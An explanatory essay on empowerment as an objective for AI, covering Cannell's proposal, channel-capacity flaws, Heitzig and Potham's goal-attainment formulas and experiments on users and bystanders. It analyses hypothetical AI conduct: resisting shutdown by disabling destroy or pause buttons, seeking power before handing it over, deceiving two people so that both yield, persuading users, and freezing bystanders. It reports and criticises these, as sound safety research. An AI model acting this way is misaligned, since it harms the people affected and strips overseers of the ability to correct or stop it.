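Suppose a box has two buttons, and a person makes ten presses. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences produces a different outcome, but the person doesn't know which sequence produces which, so their chance of getting any particular outcome is 1 in 1,024. The box has a channel capacity of 10 bits, while four clearly labelled buttons have a capacity of only 2 bits. An assistant maximizing capacity would therefore choose the box, even though the labelled buttons let the person pick the best of four outcomes every time.

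Scrambling has no effect on the score because mutual information does not depend on which action leads to which outcome. If *g* is any rule that gives each state a different new state, then:

$$I(A; g(S')) = I(A; S')$$

Counting only the sequences a person could find doesn't help either, because the person can easily press any of the 1,024 but doesn't know where each one leads.

The commenter gave another reason why the box would beat an AI that did what people wanted. People may prefer to limit their own power because they want others to have some, fear that power would corrupt them, or want to be sure that they can't destroy the sun with a typing error. An AI that followed this preference would leave them with less capacity than the box, which has no such limits.

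The thread shows no reply from Cannell, but his emphasis on the long term suggests one. A randomly chosen future would probably leave people with little power, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would avoid it. This reply works if the person uses the box once, but less well if the box keeps turning their every movement into large, distinct effects, because their measured power then stays high for life. The example seems to succeed against capacity as a complete objective, but it has less force against an assistant that can offer only ordinary help, such as opening doors or moving obstacles, whose effects people can see for themselves.

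Effective empowerment, which uses a person's actual behaviour, has a different limit. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can also be written as the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty that remains once the later state is known:

$$I(A; S') = H(A) - H(A \mid S') \le H(A)$$

The remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so the score can't exceed *H*(*A*), the entropy of the person's actions, which measures how unpredictable those actions are. Someone who chooses one of two buttons nine times in ten can score at most 0.47 bits, however reliable the buttons are, while someone who tosses a coin to decide can score 1 bit. A person who knows what they want and consistently chooses it therefore scores low.

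This makes the comparison with the box worse. If the person presses their favourite of the four labelled buttons 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, their effective empowerment is about 0.24 bits. In front of the box, they have no basis for choosing, so they may well press at random, which gives the full 10 bits. An assistant trained on this score would have a reason to keep people undecided or confused about their options.

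### Whose power the AI would measure

All these calculations assume that the AI can identify who is acting. Byrnes said he had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and doubted that an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment from everyday examples. He suggested that designers write down a formula and train the AI on many worked examples. Cannell replied that he had always meant empowerment to be built into the AI's objective.

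Calculating empowerment requires specifying which actions count. Cannell noted that one could calculate it for any output channel, including one that no agent controls. A reader of another of his essays observed that an AI might treat a human body as a collection of atoms, or a person with their clothes and phone as a single agent, and would empower something different in each case. Cannell answered that an AI with a brain-like design would learn to model people much as people model one another. The reader partly agreed and no longer saw failure to find the right concept as the main concern, but social power still seemed to them hard to separate from subtle human instincts.

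Much can depend on where the AI draws the boundary around what it empowers. Cannell wrote in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI empowering a narrowly defined group of people might seek to end reproduction, and that a broader target, such as humanity in general, would weaken this tendency. He was open to including animals and even abstract agents. If the boundary includes people's tools, it may also include the AI itself, which could then raise a person's score by increasing its own control. The lunar lander measure allowed this when it counted what the pilot and copilot could do together.

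### Power for the AI first

Cannell wrote in the essay that an altruistic AI would also begin by seeking power for itself, because instrumental convergence applies to the goal of empowering people too. He thought it would probably start by improving itself. Its plans would at first look much like a selfish AI's and would diverge only later, depending on how far ahead each AI looked and how heavily it discounted the future. He called this "probably bad news for alignment", because people could not easily distinguish the two by their actions or words.

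Cannell proposed checking the AI's internal workings, looking for proofs of its goals, and testing it in "simboxes", simulated worlds sealed off from the real one, where the divergence might appear sooner. These proposals are reasonable, but they make safety depend more on the checks and less on the target. The simulations would also have to run long enough for the divergence to appear. Cannell's case for empowerment is strongest when the AI plans for the very long term, which is also when an altruistic AI has most reason to spend a long time gathering power.

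Cannell expected the AI to hand this power over eventually. He thought a truly altruistic AI would support uploading (copying human minds onto computers), while a selfish one would not. Once people were uploaded, the AI might find that the best way to empower them was to give all its computing power to them, and that it no longer had a reason to exist. He considered human empowerment the only reasonably simple objective that would plausibly lead an AI to step down, but warned that the AI might first want to influence the design of future minds in ways people would dislike.

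When the AI should hand over power depends on the discount factor. Suppose people have no power until the handover and then keep a constant amount, which is larger the longer the AI waits. At a discount factor of 0.99, the AI should wait another year if doing so would raise that amount by more than about 1%, and at 0.999 the threshold falls to just over 0.1%. As the factor approaches 1, where Cannell's convergence formula is supposed to hold, almost any continuing improvement justifies further delay. The AI would hand over sooner if people could use the resources as well as it could, but Cannell expected this only after uploading.

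The critic who gave the stair fence example also doubted that the handover would be safe, since people could use great power to kill or torture. Cannell accepted that people might make mistakes, but expected the AI to have made them better at foreseeing consequences. He said that if power were spread broadly, the result would not be so different from humanity advancing without AI.

Corrigibility would let people intervene before the handover if something went wrong. Cannell argued in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that corrigibility is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective, so it is not needed if human empowerment is sufficient. That follows, but his other concessions undermine the premise that empowerment is sufficient. He wanted to combine empowerment with learned human values for the short term, and he left open whether corrigibility would help in such mixed designs.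 He also accepted that people might be unable to tell from an AI's behaviour whether it had the right objective, which is when they would most need to be able to stop it.

An empowerment maximizer might still accept an off switch, since the switch gives people another option. Cannell made the broader claim that an AI seeking someone's empowerment would also give them power over itself. Suppose a person has eight outcomes within reach while the AI is running, or 3 bits. A switch adds a ninth and raises the figure to 3.17 bits. But suppose switching the AI off would leave the person only two outcomes, or 1 bit. If the AI expects them to press the switch with a probability above about 8%, their average power after that choice would be higher without the switch, so the AI has a reason to keep them from using it.

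The philosopher Bales distinguishes power to act from power over others, which helps to separate the harmless part of Cannell's concession from the dangerous part. An AI can increase its power to act by gaining knowledge or building more computers, and people may lose nothing by it, whereas gaining authority over people or making them dependent on it increases its power over them. Empowerment does not distinguish between these kinds of power, and Cannell noted that much of an agent's control over the future is exercised through other agents, so an agent seeking empowerment will also seek social influence.

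An altruistic AI would have a reason not to take power over people by locking them in, because that would lower their empowerment score. It would have less reason to avoid persuasion, which can change the options people choose without removing any. Cannell himself expected that an AI could easily use "clever words" to steer people towards greater power.

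## Revised objectives and tests with more than one person (2025–2026)

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) were, as far as they knew, the first to train a language model to empower its users. The model's job was to finish programmers' lines of code, a more modest use than Cannell had in mind. They wanted an assistant that would write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

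To train a coding assistant for empowerment, researchers took programs written by another language model, cut each one at a random point, and estimated how probable the text after the cut was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with a model that lacked this training and was limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. When asked which they would enjoy using more, 78% chose the empowerment assistant (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other model's. But it made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so each person accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other model's. Participants may have preferred it simply because it interrupted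 them less often.

The connection to the original measure is loose. Ellis and colleagues considered only the programmer's next token. Effective empowerment cannot exceed the entropy of a person's actions, so they used that entropy as a bound and estimated it from a single sample. If the next piece of text is predictable, writing it gives the programmer little empowerment, so the assistant may as well write it. But unpredictable text doesn't necessarily give the programmer much empowerment, since an arbitrary variable name is also hard to predict. The assistant also never calculates what the programmer could do afterwards. The study supports a sensible rule for when an assistant should stop writing, but it is weak evidence about an AI that plans to increase people's power.

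### What happens to bystanders

The coding assistant affected only its user. In a shared space, one person's gain in control can be another's loss, as Salge and Polani noticed in 2017. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025, revised 2026), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues measured this loss for a bystander, someone an assistant affects but does not serve.

Yang and colleagues used 400 computer-generated layouts, each a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander were programs that took the shortest path to a goal square and received a new goal on arrival. One version of the assistant maximized the user's effective empowerment over three steps. Another tried to get the user to their goal. Yang and colleagues call this second method goal inference, although according to their appendix this assistant knew the user's goal. They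 counted a bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, with 100 layouts for each level of capability.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
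| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives is statistically significant only in the bottom two rows. The jump to 96% probably occurs because a moving bystander sometimes gets in the user's way, and an assistant that pursues only the user's goal can prevent this by freezing the bystander. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so because its estimate of the user's future already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Neither objective gave the bystander any weight, so this restraint came only from how the assistant estimated the user's future.

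Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so would not have helped the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so it can outscore an assistant that ignores the bystander. In another layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run.

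These percentages do not measure how often bystanders would lose control in ordinary settings. The program that generated the layouts started the user in a spot with few exits and surrounded by boxes, so that the user would need help. It placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The experiment does establish that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control without aiming to, and that the size of the problem depends on the objective.

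As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximizes the sum of the two people's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. The user-empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these, and the reported results cover only those 106. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached goals more often and the user less often. The 52% is therefore a success rate among known failures, and the results don't show how the joint objective would affect users in layouts where the bystander had not been disempowered.

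### Counting attainable goals

Another drawback of a plain sum is that it gives the same total whether two people have three bits each or one has six and the other has none. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that distinguishes these cases and uses a different measure of each person's power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived a revised version from explicit axioms.

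Their measure, goal-attainment power, starts from a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world, and the AI does not try to find out which goal the person actually has. For a person *h*, the formula is:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \left(C_h^{\,g}\right)^{\zeta}$$

*C* is the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if they pursued it, reduced for any delay. The parameter ζ must be greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliable control. At ζ = 2, two goals that the person can attain for certain count as 2, while four goals that they would attain half the time count as only 4 × ¼ = 1.

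To calculate *C*, the AI needs a model of what the person would do in pursuit of each goal, including their mistakes and gaps in knowledge. This solves several earlier problems. Someone who always presses the same button no longer scores low, because the measure considers what would happen if they wanted something else. The AI also has a reason to tell a safe's owner the code, because the measure accounts for what the owner doesn't know.

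The measure also reverses the ranking of the encrypting box, which had 10 bits of channel capacity, and the four labelled buttons, which had 2. Suppose that ζ = 2, there is no discounting, and the possible goals are the final outcomes and the current state, which the 2026 axioms require some goal to include. A person who presses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of any particular outcome from the box:

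$$I_{\text{box}} = \log_2\left(1 + 1{,}024 \times \frac{1}{1{,}024^2}\right) \approx 0.001 \qquad I_{\text{buttons}} = \log_2(1 + 4) \approx 2.3$$

The box is now worth almost nothing unless the person learns the code, which makes it worth 10 bits again. The 2025 version did not count the current state in this way and gave even lower scores. In an example with two tasks and two unlabelled buttons, Heitzig and Potham found that the buttons scored −1 bit at ζ = 2, while an AI that simply picked a task left the person with 0. An AI with this objective would therefore label the buttons and commit to respecting the labels.

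### Adding up people

To combine everyone's power at a given moment, Heitzig and Potham use a second formula:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the objective penalizes inequality. At ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each score −log₂(⅛ + ⅛), which equals 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the score is −log₂(1/64 + 1), or about −0.02. The powerful person's gain hardly matters because their term in the sum was already small.

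The full objective also combines scores over time and across uncertain futures, again favouring evenness. The AI maximizes it only "softly", choosing better actions more often than worse ones instead of always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham intend this to protect against Goodhart's law, in case their measure misses some important aspect of power.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set ξ, which controls how much weight the score gives to people with the least power, to 1. They chose this value so that no gain to one other person who already had at least 1 bit could justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. Gains to two others could still justify it, for example if each rose from 1 bit to more than 2. In 2026, they proved that protecting one person's last bit against gains to *k* others with 1 bit each requires *k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1. To provide that protection in a world of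 8 billion people, ξ would have to be about 33, and the score would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power. The axioms require only that ξ be positive, so designers would have to decide how much one person may lose for the benefit of others.

Designers would also have to choose the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some kinds of goal more finely than others distorts the measure and makes manipulation possible. They also expect problems with population. Under their formula, a group of four people with 3 bits each scores 1, while a group of two such people scores 2. The model is defined for a fixed group of people, but if designers applied it to a changing population without adjustment, each birth would lower the score.

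Even the aversion to inequality has exceptions. In one example from the 2025 paper, two people share one unit of a resource, and each person's power in bits is the square of their share. Giving it all to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other none, while an equal split gives each a quarter of a bit. At ξ = 1, the AI prefers the unequal division.

### Menus, commands and off switches

Heitzig and Potham worked out what an AI with their objective would do in several small situations. An AI that maximized channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, but theirs stops adding options when people's mistakes begin to outweigh the extra choice. If β again measures how consistently a person picks the better option, the best number is about:

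$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

At β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives 19 options, from which the person would pick the one they wanted only about 53% of the time. The limit may therefore be less helpful to them than it sounds.

The AI also asks people to confirm commands. Suppose a person presses the wrong button one time in ten and has a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If the AI obeys at once, their discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the extra delay, so the AI asks once and then obeys. The 2025 paper recommended asking twice, but its formula left out the delay in the first round.

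The result on shutdown is less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham considered an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A working button adds to what the person can do, but pressing it takes away the AI's help. For most settings, the AI leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because pressing that one would end its help permanently.

In their numerical example, the person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI's discount factor is 0.99. The AI allows itself to be paused if it expects to spend less than about one step in eleven paused. This limit falls quickly as the AI becomes more useful. If the person could attain only 50 goals alone, the same formula gives a limit of about one step in a hundred. Cannell had expected an AI with such a goal to give people power over itself, but in this model it does so only when they are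 unlikely to use that power much or would lose little by using it.

The model also leaves out the main reason for having a pause button, which is to correct the AI's mistakes, because it assumes that the AI's help actually increases the person's power. An AI with a faulty model of people or a badly chosen list of goals would overestimate its usefulness and be more likely to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will break down or become corrupted. This should discourage the AI from making people dependent on it, but they have not shown that it would keep the pause button working.

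The revision also doesn't settle the dispute about people who choose to have fewer options. The 2025 paper considers an AI that can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. If the person can attain 100 goals while awake and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that they will take it is below about one in a million at each step. The calculation doesn't account for the person's reasons for taking it.

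### Power and false beliefs as side effects

Heitzig and Potham admit that their AI could gain power without aiming to. In one example, it opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls some part of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The AI hands those over, keeps the rest, and moves on to the next box, because handing over switches the person cannot use would waste time. The person's power grows at every step, but the AI's grows faster. If the AI must flip its own switches to reach the next box, it will. Heitzig and Potham add that soft maximization makes matters worse when a switch could destroy the world, since the AI might flip it by mistake. They consider it debatable whether an AI's growing power is a problem if people's power grows too.

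The AI might also deceive people to increase their power. Suppose two people must each decide whether to insist or yield. If both yield, each has a 3 in 4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one insists, that person succeeds for certain and the other has a 1 in 3 chance. If both insist, each has a 1 in 6 chance. A person who expects the other to insist does better by yielding, so the AI can get both to yield by convincing each that the other will insist. That outcome scores about −1.8 bits with both parameters as above, compared with −3.3 bits when their beliefs are correct and one of them insists. Heitzig and Potham write that the higher total might justify the manipulation, though they also propose a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and how they behave.

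So far, these are mostly theoretical results about small models. In the 2025 paper's one experiment, an AI on a grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without knowing the person's goal. It succeeded in all five training runs. The grid had only one person, so the experiment could not test how the objective treats inequality. Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper on larger environments and empirical tests, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. They also call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach.

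Research on how people use AI has adopted a different definition of disempowerment, under which the deception in the two-person example would be a harm in itself. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". Someone who lets an AI write a public comment that misstates their view is disempowered, even though they can still write another. A prisoner with few options may not be disempowered in this sense, because they may still understand their situation and act on their own values.

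The researchers could seldom see what users did after a conversation, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found this potential to be severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but more often when people discussed relationships or other personal matters. Some users asked the AI for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged, and a few later regretted messages that no longer felt like their own. None of this necessarily lowers a person's channel capacity. A well-written script could even raise their goal-attainment power by making more of their possible goals easier to reach.

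Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training an assistant on immediate approval could therefore encourage such conversations, which is a reason to look for another target. But to identify these conversations, Sharma and colleagues had to ask whether users' beliefs were true and whether their choices reflected what they cared about. An empowerment objective omits the second question by design, and under it the truth of people's beliefs matters only where false ones would reduce their power.
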